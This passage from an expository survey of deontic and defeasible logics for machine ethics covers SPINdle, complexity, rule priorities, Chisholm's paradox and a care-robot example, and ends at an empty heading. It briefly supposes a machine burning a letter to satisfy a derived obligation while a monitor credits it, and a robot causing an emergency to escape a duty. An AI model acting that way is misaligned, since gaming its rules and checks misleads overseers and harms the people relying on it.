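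Without the cyclist, nothing opposes c2, so the turn is presumably safe and r2 applies. Because r1 does not outrank r2, r2 blocks the obligation not to proceed. The chain in r1 can reach the fine only through that obligation, so the driver owes nothing. The car makes the same turn at the same red light in both cases, but the program treats it as a violation when the cyclist is there and as an exception when the cyclist is not.

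SPINdle, a program Lam and Governatori presented in 2009, automates this kind of reasoning. It takes a defeasible theory and returns its statements, each tagged to show whether it is provable and whether the conclusion is factual or deontic. Another program can then check whether an action is forbidden by searching the output for the line that tags the action's negation with +∂O. Neufeld uses SPINdle in this way to train a game-playing agent.

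### The cost of reasoning

Supporters of defeasible deontic logic often cite its speed. The results below describe how the amount of computation grows with input size, but they concern different tasks.

| Logic | Task | Cost | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional defeasible logic | Find all conclusions | Linear | Strict rules, defeasible rules, defeaters and priorities |
| The 2012 deontic extension | Find all conclusions | Linear | Obligations, permissions and chains, but no constitutive rules |
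| The 2015 extension | Find all conclusions | Linear | Beliefs, obligations, desires, goals and intentions |
| Reiter's default logic | Find what holds in every extension | Π₂ᵖ-hard | Even very simple classes of defaults |
| SDL | Test whether a formula is consistent | PSPACE-complete | All formulas, including nested operators |

*Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* describes an algorithm that simplifies the theory as it draws conclusions. When the algorithm proves a statement, it deletes that statement from the premises of other rules, and when it refutes one, it deletes the rules that have it as a premise. It therefore handles each occurrence of a statement only a limited number of times, which keeps its running time proportional to the size of the theory.

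The 2012 result does not cover the red-light theory, because that system requires every ordinary premise to be a given fact, and "safe" is a conclusion. The 2015 system has belief rules that can supply such premises, and Neufeld also gives a linear-time result for theories with constitutive rules. Size is no great obstacle in practice either. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (Maher et al., 2020) reports experiments indicating that its approach can handle billions of facts.

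Default logic, which Prakken used for his example, requires much more computation than defeasible logic. Cautious reasoning in default logic, which accepts only conclusions that hold in every extension, is Π₂ᵖ-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem in a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP, the class that contains many well-known scheduling and puzzle problems. Twenty independent conflicts between equally strong defaults produce 2²⁰ extensions, more than a million, whereas defeasible logic leaves the 20 conflicts unresolved. Someone who accepts Prakken's argument for combining two existing logics therefore still has to choose the nonmonotonic one with care.

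The proof that SDL is PSPACE-complete goes back to Richard Ladner's 1977 work on modal logics. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them. Some of the difficulty comes from obligations about obligations. Without these, testing an SDL formula is about as hard as testing a formula of ordinary propositional logic, and no known method does that in linear time.

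The comparison with SDL is between two logics that do different jobs. SDL accepts any combination of "and", "or", "not" and "if", while defeasible deontic logic accepts only rules with simple premises and conclusions. "The robot ought to call a nurse or a doctor" is a formula of SDL, but in the 2012 system the designer has to invent a new term such as "call for help" and define what counts as doing it. This restriction accounts for much, but not all, of defeasible deontic logic's speed. *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* points out that default logic remains intractable even when its facts and defaults are simpler than the rules of defeasible logic.

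### Where the priorities come from

In the red-light theory, the driver owes a fine because c2 does not outrank c3. If the designer reversed the priority, the turn would count as safe even with a cyclist beside the car, and the driver would owe no fine. The logic permits this reversal. Governatori and colleagues describe the priority relation as a binary relation that determines the relative strength of two rules. A critic can reasonably say that the moral judgement is in the priorities and that the logic only derives what follows from them.

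One of their own examples supports this. The Italian constitution guarantees equal treatment but also tells the state to remove obstacles to equality, so a public employer might favour women or disabled people when hiring. If it can favour only one applicant, a disabled man or a non-disabled woman, someone must rank them. Governatori and colleagues suppose that disability reinforces a more serious disadvantage in this case, and they write a rule that permits hiring the man as the first choice and the woman as the second, so they have done all the balancing before the program starts.

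The objection is correct, but it also applies to the rival logics. SDL needs a set of acceptable worlds, Bringsjord and colleagues needed a ranking of hospital outcomes, and Kowalski and Satoh needed a preference among models. Defeasible logic at least divides the judgement into comparisons between pairs of rules, which people can inspect and dispute one at a time. There may be many pairs, since ten rules for an action and ten against it give 100. In law, some of the answers come from outside the program because a legal system ranks its sources, placing a constitution above a city regulation, for example, but morality has no such ranking that everyone accepts.

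A missing priority between rules is a more practical danger. Governatori and colleagues consider one rule that bans vehicles from a park and another that obliges them to enter in an emergency. If nobody has ranked the two rules, an ambulance has no duty to enter and no duty to stay out. Both choices are then *weakly* permitted, meaning only that the program cannot derive a prohibition on either. An ambulance crew that waits at the gate has broken no rule, and the program gives no warning that its designer forgot to rank the rules.

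### Proof rules and meaning

SDL has a semantics that defines when "O p" is true, and logicians can check the axioms against it. Defeasible logic began with the proof conditions. *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* states that the proof theory defines the logic, and Governatori and Rotolo call their own view of deontic logic purely syntactic. "p is obligatory" then means little more than "these rules derive O p". If a proof condition gives a strange result, as with the unpaid invoice, it is hard to say whether the condition is wrong or the norm means something unexpected.

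A theory whose only rule is p → p illustrates the problem. The rule gives no support for p, because its premise is p itself. But under the proof conditions, the logic can refute p only if it has already refuted p, so it can neither prove nor refute it. The same thing happens with an obligation that depends on itself. A rule that has "p is not obligatory" as a premise will then never apply, even though no sensible argument makes p obligatory.

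One reply is a possible-worlds semantics for modal defeasible logic that Governatori and others proposed in 2012, which *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* refers to. Another comes from *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang 2020), which shows that a substantial part of the logic of ⊗ translates into classical modal logic, whose semantics is well understood. Lang's result concerns chains and does not explain how one rule defeats another.

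These results make it less likely that the logic has an undetected incoherence. They give weaker support to the proof conditions, because a semantics that logicians construct to fit existing rules will agree with those rules whether or not they are good. A clear semantics is also not enough, since SDL has clear possible worlds and still makes the European data protection case inconsistent. A designer can better test the logic by checking its conclusions in cases where people already know the answer.

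## Broken obligations and exceptions to obligations

People often agree about what someone who has done wrong should do next, so broken duties make good test cases for a logic of obligation. The most famous test case, published by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in 1963, involves a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which arises because someone has violated another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the everyday examples that if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise, and if you don't return your library books on time, you must pay a fine.

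An exception to an obligation can look very similar to a rule about what to do after breaking it. "If your passenger is bleeding to death, drive as fast as you need to" and "If you have broken the speed limit, pay the fine" both cover driving over the limit. But the first rule removes the duty to keep to the limit, while the second leaves it in force. Much of the disagreement between the approaches is about how a logic should represent this difference.

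### Chisholm's paradox

Bringsjord and colleagues retell Chisholm's story with a surgeon called Jones. He ought to perform life-saving surgery. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he will. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient he will. He doesn't perform it. All four statements could easily be true in a real hospital.

Let s be "Jones performs the surgery" and t be "Jones tells the patient that he is going to". In standard deontic logic (SDL), a contradiction follows in four more lines.

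| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O s | Premise |
| 2 | O(s → t) | Premise |
| 3 | ¬s → O¬t | Premise |
| 4 | ¬s | Premise |
| 5 | O s → O t | Line 2 and axiom K |
| 6 | O t | Lines 1 and 5, by modus ponens |
| 7 | O¬t | Lines 3 and 4, by modus ponens |
| 8 | ¬O¬t | Line 6 and axiom D |

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, so a hospital robot that reasoned in SDL could derive any duty at all once Jones had failed to operate.

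The conditionals are an obvious suspect, because line 2 has the operator outside the "if" and line 3 has it inside. Writing both in the same way removes the contradiction, but it also makes one premise redundant:

- If line 2 becomes s → O t, it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false first part is true.
- If line 3 becomes O(¬s → ¬t), it follows from line 1. Jones operates in every acceptable world, so the conditional inside the brackets is true in all of them.

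In English, none of the four statements follows from the others. The redundancy also shows that the new formulas no longer express what the originals meant. Line 1 also implies O(¬s → t), which would require Jones to tell the patient about an operation he isn't going to perform. And O(¬s → ¬t) gives Jones no guidance, because O¬t doesn't follow from it and the fact that he has failed to operate.

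Another option is to drop axiom D, so that lines 6 and 7 can both be true. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Jones would then face a dilemma that the story doesn't contain. Without D, SDL also makes everything obligatory whenever two obligations conflict, because no world can then be acceptable.

SDL can derive odd obligations even from consistent premises. Suppose that you ought to keep a promise, that you ought to apologise if you don't, and that you don't. SDL derives an obligation to apologise and combines it with the obligation to keep the promise, so that you ought to keep the promise *and* apologise for not keeping it. Prakken and Sergot called this the *pragmatic oddity*. Van der Torre (1997) uses it in *Reasoning about Obligations* to argue against solving contrary-to-duty paradoxes by deleting obligations until the rest are consistent. The promise example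 is already consistent, so this method would delete nothing and the odd obligation would remain.

### Conditional obligation and the best remaining worlds

Conditional obligation is a better repair because O(p | q) depends only on the best worlds where q is true. The premises about Jones become O s, O(t | s) and O(¬t | ¬s), and the following ranking makes them all true.

| Rank | Jones operates | He tells the patient that he will |
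|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes |

He operates in the best world, so O s is true. He tells the patient in the better of the two worlds where he operates, so O(t | s) is true. He says nothing in the better of the two worlds where he doesn't operate, so O(¬t | ¬s) is true. The premises are consistent and none is redundant. For example, swapping ranks 2 and 4 makes only the third premise false.

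This repair works because a new condition can remove an obligation. Jones tells the patient in the best world, so O t holds without any condition, but O(t | ¬s) is false. Logicians call the step from O(p | q) to O(p | q and r) *strengthening the antecedent*, and the ranking makes this step invalid. Van der Torre cites the logician Carlos Alchourrón, who defined a defeasible conditional as one that doesn't allow strengthening the antecedent. To work out what Jones ought to do now from a conditional obligation, we have to include everything known about his situation in the condition. Once we learn that he isn't going to operate, he is no longer obligated to tell the patient.

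Conditional obligation still involves defeasible reasoning, because an agent may have to withdraw a conclusion about its obligations when it learns new facts. Supporters of conditional obligation can say that their logic is monotonic, since a new premise about the ranking never removes a conclusion about the ranking. But the ranking only moves the defeasibility from the rules of inference to the conditional.

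Carmo and Jones, whose logic gave the intended answer in the data protection case, also distinguish ideal from actual obligations. In the promise story, you ideally ought to keep your promise and not apologise, but once you have settled on breaking it, you actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" has the same meaning in both sentences, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. An engineer can avoid the first problem by defining a separate operator for each kind of obligation, but the second is harder to solve. If a robot is guided by its actual obligations, and these depend on what it has already decided, then deciding to break a duty could stop that duty from guiding it.

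### Cancelling and overshadowing

The ranking shows what Jones ought to do after his failure, but not what happened to the duty he broke. In *Cancelling and overshadowing*, van der Torre and Tan (1995) distinguish two ways an obligation can stop guiding action. An exception *cancels* the obligation, so it is no longer in force. A violation only *overshadows* it, which means that it is still in force but the agent can no longer act on it.

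Van der Torre illustrates cancelling with an example from Horty. You should not eat with your fingers, but if someone serves you asparagus, you should. A diner who eats asparagus with their fingers has broken no rule. Robbery is an example of overshadowing. People ought not to rob you, but if someone does, others ought to help you. The duty not to rob you still holds after the robbery, which is why the thief deserves punishment.

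Ordinary defeasible logic only has to cancel presumptions, because nothing remains of the presumption that Fido is harmless once we know that he bites. Prakken and Sergot therefore treat violation as separate from defeasibility. Van der Torre calls it a second kind of defeasibility, because violations and exceptions both prevent a reasoner from strengthening the antecedent. All three agree that a violated obligation remains in force, which matters more to a designer than how violation is classified.

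Some logicians tried to solve Chisholm's paradox with cancelling alone. In their view, the rule for a surgeon who doesn't operate is more specific than the duty to tell the patient, so it overrides that duty. This gives the right answer for Jones, but van der Torre argues that it does so for the wrong reason. Without that rule, which is the third premise, nothing overrides the duty to tell the patient, so a surgeon who refuses to operate ought to say that he will. That is clearly wrong, because the duty to tell depended on his operating.

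Van der Torre's labelled deontic logic avoids this. It gives each obligation a label that records what the premises used to derive it require. The duty to tell the patient depends on the duty to operate, so its label includes s. A reasoner may not apply an obligation in circumstances that contradict its label, so the duty to tell lapses when Jones doesn't operate (¬s), whether or not the third premise is included.

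Relying on specificity alone to identify exceptions can excuse murder. James Forrester's paradox includes the rules "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently". The second rule is more specific, and it conflicts with the first because killing someone gently is still killing them. If every more specific rule that conflicts with a general one counted as an exception, the second rule would cancel the first, and someone who murdered gently would have done nothing wrong.

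### Ideality and normality

A single ranking of worlds runs into a similar difficulty. Van der Torre and Tan (1999), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, illustrate it with a variant of the cottage regulations:

1. There should not be a fence around the cottage.
2. If the cottage is next to a cliff, there should be a white fence.
3. If there is a fence, it should be white.

An inspector finds a white fence. If the cottage is next to a cliff, the owner has complied, because the cliff cancels the first rule. Otherwise, the owner has violated that rule, although the fence is the right colour.

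A single ranking can't represent this properly. Rule 1 means that none of the best worlds has a fence, and rule 2 means that the best of the worlds with a cliff all have one. If one of the best worlds had a cliff, it would both have a fence and lack one, so none of them has a cliff. Whatever holds in all the best worlds is obligatory, so the ranking wrongly implies that the owner violates an obligation by having a cottage next to a cliff.

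Tan and van der Torre (1995) therefore proposed two rankings in *DefDiode*. The *ideality ordering* ranks worlds by how well people respect the norms, so an unauthorised fence lowers a world's rank. The *normality ordering* ranks worlds by how typical they are, and a cliff lowers a world's rank only in this ordering.

The update semantics builds both rankings by adding the rules one at a time. Each rule means "normally, p ought to be done if q is", and compares only the most normal worlds where p holds with the most normal ones where it doesn't. A new rule refines the existing ideality ordering if it fits that ordering, and otherwise creates a new level of exceptional worlds.

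Suppose the system has already processed rule 1, so that worlds without a fence rank above worlds with one. Rule 3 is compatible with this ordering. Rule 1 doesn't rank fences by colour, so the system can put worlds with white fences first among the worlds with a fence. Rule 2 conflicts with the ordering, because among worlds with a cliff, rule 1 ranks those without a fence higher and rule 2 ranks those with a fence higher. The system therefore treats the cliff worlds as exceptional and reverses the ordering among them. In this way it can classify rule 2 as an exception and rule 3 as a contrary-to-duty obligation, although both begin with "if".

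Van der Torre and Tan treat a failure to do what a rule requires as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the rule. They argue from law that criminals should have as few opportunities as possible to pass off a crime as an exceptional case. This policy is sensible when lawmakers have already written down the main exceptions. It is rather strict for a robot with an incomplete rulebook, because breaking a rule in an unforeseen emergency would count as a violation until someone added a rule for that emergency.

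The method also requires a lot of computation. General rules have to come before the specific rules that override them, so a full check considers every possible order of the rules, and ten rules can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

### Expectations and norms in description logic

*Deontic Defeasible Description Logic* (Casini, Meyer and colleagues, July 2026) applies the same idea to *description logics*, which computer scientists use to reason about categories such as "adult" and "PhD student". It ranks individuals instead of worlds, using two independent rankings, one for how typical they are and one for how good they are. "A C is usually a D" is true when the most typical members of C are all in D, and "a C ought to be a D" is true when the best members of C are all in D.

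Casini and colleagues use a tax example to show the problem with using norms alone. In the example, PhD students ought not to pay tax, but those who work ought to. The ranking procedure classifies working PhD students as exceptional, which means that nobody who respects all the norms can be one. Casini and colleagues also discuss the rules "do not kill" and "if you kill, do it gently". Killers are exceptional in the same sense as working students, so the procedure does not distinguish an exception to an obligation from a violation of one.

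The second version uses both rankings. It combines the expectation that PhD students usually don't work with the norms that workers ought to pay tax and non-workers ought not to. The working student is now untypical, but no longer less than ideal. The system derives that PhD students presumably ought not to pay tax and that working PhD students presumably ought to.

The definition of "presumably ought" has the awkward consequence that every expectation becomes a presumptive obligation. To find out whether a C presumably ought to be a D, the system selects the most typical Cs, then the best of those, and checks whether they are all Ds. The most typical PhD students have no job, so the best of them have no job either, and the system must conclude that PhD students presumably ought not to have one. In the update semantics, van der Torre and Tan had rejected this test because it turns what people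 normally do into what they ought to do. Van der Torre also co-wrote the 2026 paper.

Plain obligations don't have this problem, because they depend only on the ranking for norms. But a program that used presumptive obligations would have to check separately whether a norm contributed to the conclusion. Otherwise, if care robots usually entered rooms uncalled, the program could derive that they presumably ought to do so.

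In the worst case, reasoning with the combined rankings is no harder than reasoning in the underlying description logic, which can already take exponential time. The decision procedures reuse existing reasoning software. They don't yet cover named individuals, so they can determine what robots that enter uncalled ought to do, but can't handle a particular robot that has done so.

### A care robot outside a bedroom

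The following example is invented. A care robot on night duty has three rules:

1. It ought not to enter a patient's room.
2. If it breaks rule 1, it ought to report the breach.
3. If the patient calls for help, it ought to enter.

In case 1, nobody calls and the robot enters, so it has broken a duty that is still in force and ought to report this. In case 2, the patient calls and the robot enters, so it has done what it ought to do and has nothing to report.

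Let e be "the robot enters", c be "the patient calls" and r be "the robot reports that it broke rule 1". Rule 2 depends on a breach of rule 1. A reparation chain can express this breach directly, but in the other three logics the designer has to describe it as "the robot enters and the patient has not called".

Defeasible rules can be written without an obligation operator. By default the robot stays out, when called it enters, and the rule about calls has priority. These rules work well for planning. In case 1, however, the fact that the robot entered overrides the conclusion that it stays out, so the program records no breach. It still derives a report from rule 2, but only because the designer described an uncalled entry in that rule. If the hospital later lets robots enter during a fire, someone has to add that exception to rule 2 as well, or the robot will report breaches that never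 happened.

In SDL, the rules become O¬e, (e and ¬c) → O r, and c → O e. In case 1, O¬e and e are both true, so the program can detect the breach. It also derives O r. But SDL combines the two duties into O(¬e and r), so the robot ought both to stay out and to report that it went in. The designer might reasonably add that if the robot stays out, it ought not to report a breach. This rule, written as O(¬e → ¬r), produces Chisholm's contradiction.

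Case 2 becomes contradictory as soon as the patient calls, before the robot has moved. The robot ought to enter because of the call, and it ought not to enter because rule 1 has no exception. The designer could restrict rule 1 to nights when nobody calls, but then SDL could not derive the duty to stay out until the robot had established that nobody had called.

With conditional obligation and a single ranking of worlds, the rules are O¬e, O(r | e and ¬c) and O(e | c). The following ranking of five worlds satisfies them. It omits the three worlds with false reports, which rank lowest.

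| Rank | Patient calls | Robot enters | Robot reports a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | no | no |

The robot gets good advice in both cases. If it has entered uncalled, the best remaining world is at rank 3, where it reports the breach. If the patient has called, the best world is at rank 2, where it enters and reports nothing. The odd joint duty doesn't arise, because the duty to report is conditional on the robot having entered uncalled.

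However, the diagnosis in case 2 is wrong. The robot stays out in the best world, so O¬e is true, and the robot counts as violating this obligation by entering, even though it was answering a call. Nobody calls in the best world either, so the ranking also implies that patients ought not to call for help. A second ranking would solve both problems by treating nights with a call as less normal. Entering after a call could then be just as ideal as staying out on a quiet night.

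Defeasible deontic logic needs only two rules here, because a reparation chain combines rules 1 and 2:

- a: ⇒O ¬e ⊗ r. The robot ought not to enter, or failing that must report the breach.
- b: c ⇒O e. If the patient calls, the robot ought to enter.

Rule b has priority over rule a. In case 1, nobody has called, so b doesn't apply and a imposes the duty to stay out. The fact that the robot entered doesn't remove this duty, because facts and obligations have separate tags. The program therefore finds a breach and moves along the chain to the duty to report. In case 2, b applies and defeats the duty to stay out. The program derives a duty to enter, which the robot has fulfilled. It can't reach the duty to report, because the chain leads there only if the duty to stay out is in force.

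The pragmatic oddity could return if the logic allowed the program to combine the two duties in case 1. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo address this in a chapter of *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Liu, Marra and colleagues (2021). In their logic, the program can derive a joint duty only if it can derive each part without first deriving a violation of another part. In case 1, it can derive the duty to report only after establishing that the robot went in, so it rejects the joint duty. The same test works when a breach leads to the second duty through several intermediate conclusions, a connection that a designer might miss when reading the rules. This version also requires the program to derive the breach before moving along a chain, whereas missing information was enough in the 2012 system.

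| Logic | Case 1: the robot enters uncalled | Case 2: the robot enters after a call |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible rules without an operator | A report, but no recorded breach | No breach, but no recorded duty either |
| SDL | A breach, and a duty to stay out and report it | Contradiction |
| Conditional obligation with one ranking | Correct | Correct advice, but a false breach |
| Defeasible deontic logic with a chain | Correct | Correct |

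The operator matters most in case 1. It lets the program hold both "the robot ought to stay out" and "the robot entered", so that it can detect the breach and respond to it. The operator would also be needed if the patient called and the robot stayed outside. Without it, the fact that the robot stayed out would cancel the conclusion that it enters, and nothing would show that the robot had ignored a call for help. Case 2 relies on defeasibility, which lets the call remove the duty to stay out, and with it the duty to report, although the rules for these duties don't mention calls.

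Defeasible deontic logic succeeds partly because the designer has already classified the rules. The ⊗ symbol marks reporting as a response to a breach, and the priority marks the call as an exception. The update semantics can work out this difference from the content of the rules, but only by considering them in every possible order. Defeasible deontic logic is much faster, but it can't correct the error if the designer gives a rule the wrong role. If someone wrote "enter if the patient calls" as the next step in the chain after "stay out", the robot would have no duty to help until it had broken rule 1.

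## Conflicting obligations and what follows from them

The care robot's rules stopped clashing once the designer ranked them, but some conflicts have no obvious ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who promises Jones that they will meet him and promises Smith that they won't. Each promise seems to create an obligation. If neither obligation overrides the other, the conflict is a *dilemma*. A promise that clashes with a child's emergency creates a conflict but not a dilemma, since everyone agrees that the child comes first.

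Standard deontic logic (SDL) rules out dilemmas. Let j be "you meet Jones". Under axiom D, Oj implies ¬O¬j, which contradicts O¬j, so a promise to meet Jones and a promise that requires not meeting him can't both create obligations. Some philosophers accept this because they take SDL to describe all-things-considered obligations, which remain after someone has weighed the competing prima facie ones. But then a machine needs another method for the weighing, which is the hard part.

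### Why dropping axiom D is not enough

A designer who believes in dilemmas might delete axiom D and keep the rest of SDL. The two promises are then consistent, but everything becomes obligatory, as it does in Chisholm's paradox without D. The derivation is short:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O j | The promise to Jones |
| 2 | O¬j | The promise to Smith |
| 3 | O(j and ¬j) | Lines 1 and 2, joined |
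| 4 | (j and ¬j) → q | In classical logic a contradiction implies anything |
| 5 | O q | Lines 3 and 4, by inheritance |

Logicians call this *deontic explosion*. Here q can be any statement, such as "you set fire to the hospital". Line 5 uses *inheritance*, the SDL rule that if something is obligatory, so is everything it logically implies. Inheritance and the joining step both follow from axiom K and Necessitation, so dropping axiom D does not remove them.

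Bringsjord and colleagues' robots, which act only when they can prove an action permissible, would fail differently with and without D. With D, the premises contradict each other, so the robots can prove any statement, including that any given action is permissible. Without D, every action is both obligatory and forbidden, so none is permissible. An overseer who read the hospital's rules one at a time might miss the conflict.

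The philosopher Bas van Fraassen blamed the joining step in 1973. Nobody can both meet Jones and not meet him, so he proposed joining two obligations only when it is possible to fulfil both. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, show that the explosion still happens:

1. By inheritance, O j gives O(j or q).
2. It is possible to fulfil this together with O¬j, by doing q and not meeting Jones. The restricted rule therefore allows O((j or q) and ¬j).
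3. That combination implies q, so inheritance gives O q.

Joining and inheritance are both hard to give up entirely. In van Fraassen's own test case, the commands "honour your father or your mother" and "do not honour your mother" should yield a duty to honour your father, and deriving it takes one use of each rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two duties to the conflicting promises: you ought to visit Tom, and if you visit him, you ought to hand him a letter from Jane. You clearly ought to hand over the letter, and Tom has nothing to do with Jones or Smith. But a logic that gives up joining or inheritance, or that blocks the explosion by weakening classical negation, cannot derive this duty.

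### Ross's letter and Forrester's gentle murder

Inheritance causes trouble even when no duties conflict. In Ross's paradox, it turns the duty to mail a letter, O m, into a duty to mail it or burn it, O(m or b). A machine that treats each derived obligation as a separate task and looks for the easiest way to complete it will burn the letter if that is easier than mailing it. A monitoring program that scores compliance by counting fulfilled obligations will then give the machine some credit for burning the letter.

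Some defenders of inheritance say the paradox rests on an elementary confusion. Others, including the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, say that "you ought to mail it or burn it" is true but misleading, because anyone who knew that you ought to mail the letter would say so. These replies work well for a machine that has to fulfil all its obligations together, since burning the letter would violate O m, the obligation to mail it.

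Ross's paradox is harder to dismiss for a machine that can withdraw obligations. Suppose a program has the obligation to mail a letter, O m, and derives and stores O(m or b), the obligation to mail or burn it. If the sender cancels the request and the program deletes only O m, burning the letter fulfils the obligation that remains. The designer can prevent this by recording the source of each derived obligation, as van der Torre's labels do.

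In the similar Good Samaritan paradox, Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. If a designer writes this as O(h and r), where h is "Jones helps Smith" and r is "Smith has been robbed", inheritance gives O r, an obligation that Smith be robbed. Defenders reply that the English sentence expresses a conditional duty to help Smith *if* he has been robbed, so the translation is wrong. That seems right, but a designer could easily make this mistake in a long rulebook.

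Forrester's gentle murder paradox is harder to explain away. Let k be "Smith kills Jones" and g be "Smith kills Jones gently", so that g implies k. Suppose Smith kills Jones, although he ought not to. If the rule "if you kill, kill gently" has the form k → O g, then O g follows, and inheritance gives O k. The fact that Smith kills Jones therefore implies that he ought to kill him.

One common reply is to write the rule about killing gently as O(k → g), with the operator outside the conditional. O g no longer follows, so the contradiction disappears. But as with the surgeon in Chisholm's paradox, the repaired rule is uninformative. O¬k implies both O(k → g) and O(k → ¬g), so the formula gives Smith no reason to prefer a gentle method.

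Conditional obligations avoid this particular derivation, but Parent and van der Torre give another that affects them:

1. Smith ought not to kill Jones. Someone who does not kill does not kill gently, so Smith ought not to kill Jones gently.
2. Adding the condition that Smith kills Jones gives O(¬g | k): if he kills Jones, he ought not to do it gently.

Two inferences that look harmless in other cases might together imply that a car that can no longer avoid a fatal collision has a duty not to choose the least painful one. The first goes from "drive on the right and do not kill" to "do not kill", and the second from "do not kill" to "do not kill in the morning". Parent and van der Torre conclude that combining them is a problem for every deontic logic. Logics that rank worlds block the second inference, while Governatori's defeasible deontic logic blocks the first because it has no general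 inheritance rule.

### Two promises, worked both ways

Horty developed van Fraassen's ideas with tools from nonmonotonic logic. His approach doesn't restrict which conclusions a reasoner may join. It selects among the original oughts *before* the reasoner draws any consequences:

1. List what each ought requires.
2. Form the *maximal consistent sets*. Each contains requirements that an agent can fulfil together, and adding any other requirement from the list would make that impossible.
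3. Draw every logical consequence of each set.
4. Accept as obligatory either whatever follows from *some* set or only what follows from *all* of them.

The choice in the last step is the same as the choice between the two definitions of "ought" in *Reasons as Defaults*. Thomason compares these definitions to credulous and sceptical default reasoning.

Suppose you have promised to have lunch with Ann at noon and with Ben at noon in another town. You also ought to visit Tom in the evening and to give him Jane's letter if you visit. There are two maximal consistent sets of these requirements. Both contain the two requirements about Tom, but one contains lunch with Ann and the other contains lunch with Ben.

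| Is it obligatory to ... | Some set | All sets |
|---|---|---|
| have lunch with Ann? | yes | no |
| have lunch with Ben? | yes | no |
| have lunch with both? | no | no |
| have lunch with at least one of them? | yes | yes |
| give Tom the letter? | yes | yes |
| set fire to the hospital? | no | no |

The explosion doesn't occur in either column. "Have lunch with Ann or set fire to the hospital" follows from the first set, but nothing in that set rules out lunch with Ann, so setting fire to the hospital doesn't become a duty.

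Someone who thinks that a person in a dilemma really has both duties will prefer the first column. An agent can also use it to see that it is going to break a promise and should warn somebody. But the agent can't plan from that column alone, since nobody can fulfil every duty in it. An agent can fulfil all the duties in the second column together, but that column doesn't settle which lunch to attend or record that the other friend has a complaint. A machine could reasonably compute both columns, planning from the second and using the first to work out who deserves an apology.

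Both columns depend on how the designer divides the requirements into separate oughts. If the designer writes "have lunch with Ann and visit Tom" as a single ought, the set containing lunch with Ben no longer includes the visit. The second column then contains no duty to visit Tom or give him the letter, although the oughts together still require the same things.

Priorities can break a tie between conflicting obligations, but someone has to decide how they combine, as with penalties in answer set programming. Parent and van der Torre describe an obligation of priority 3 to do both p and q, which conflicts with an obligation of priority 2 not to do p and one of priority 1 not to do q. If the highest priority always wins, the agent does p and q. If priorities add up like weights, doing both and doing neither each break obligations with a total weight of 3, so the tie remains. *A Simple Doxastic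 Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) uses weights, and its agent chooses the decision that minimises the weighted violations of its norms.

An agent can also exploit a ranking of obligations to escape its duties. In one of Parent and van der Torre's examples, a woman has promised to attend a birthday party but doesn't want to go. She leaves her coffee machine on before setting out, then leaves the party to prevent a fire. Preventing a disaster outranks keeping the promise, so her departure looks justified. Parent and van der Torre discuss a rule that would forbid her to create such a conflict. Without such a rule, a robot could avoid a task by causing an emergency.

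The overridden duty may also come back into force. You shouldn't take a child's bicycle, but if a neighbour collapses and the nearest phone is a block away, you should take it and call for help. If you take the bicycle and don't call for help, the exception doesn't apply, and taking it was wrong. A program that deleted the rule about bicycles when the neighbour collapsed would not detect this wrong.

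### Reading silence as permission

Defeasible logic doesn't form alternative sets, and when the two promises tie, the agent has neither duty. Unlike Horty's second option, it also doesn't derive a duty to have lunch with at least one of the two friends. The program therefore can't report a broken obligation if the agent stays at home.

Whether a machine may treat this silence as permission depends on what "permission" means. An act is *weakly* permitted if the norms do not prohibit it, and *strongly* permitted if they explicitly permit it. A sign that reads "No admittance. Authorised personnel only" gives authorised workers a strong permission.

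Governatori and colleagues stress that failing to derive a prohibition does not prove that there is none. A program may fail to derive one because no rule mentions the act, or because one rule forbids it and an equally strong rule requires it. If no hospital rule mentions a robot moving a chair, for example, that is a reasonable basis for letting it do so. But one rule might forbid the robot to disclose a diagnosis while another requires it to answer relatives' questions. If the robot treats that tie as permission, it may tell a patient's daughter about his cancer despite the rule against disclosure.

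The program can tell these cases apart by checking whether a rule against the act applied and another rule blocked it. A designer could let the robot perform routine acts that no rule opposes, have it refer ties to a person, and require strong permission for anything irreversible. This doesn't settle cases in which nobody is available to decide. In Governatori and colleagues' example of the ambulance at the park gate, waiting for an answer amounts to obeying the ban on vehicles.

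Requiring strong permission also raises the question of what an explicit permission implies. A patient who may have tea or coffee can normally choose either, a principle called *free choice*. But in a logic that also has an inheritance rule for permissions, permission to have tea implies permission to have tea or morphine, which by free choice implies permission to have morphine. Van der Torre and Tan say that weak permission can't satisfy free choice, so logicians have introduced separate operators for it.

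*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) considers a permission to work, relax or not pay the bill, alongside an obligation to pay it. The free choice principle alone would permit not paying, so it needs a restriction. The paper also covers *dynamic* permission, under which an act is permitted if prohibiting it would block the exercise of an explicit permission. If a hospital allows patients to receive visitors, a robot could infer from that permission, rather than from the absence of a rule about doors, that it may open the ward door to them.

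### Letting the latest instruction win

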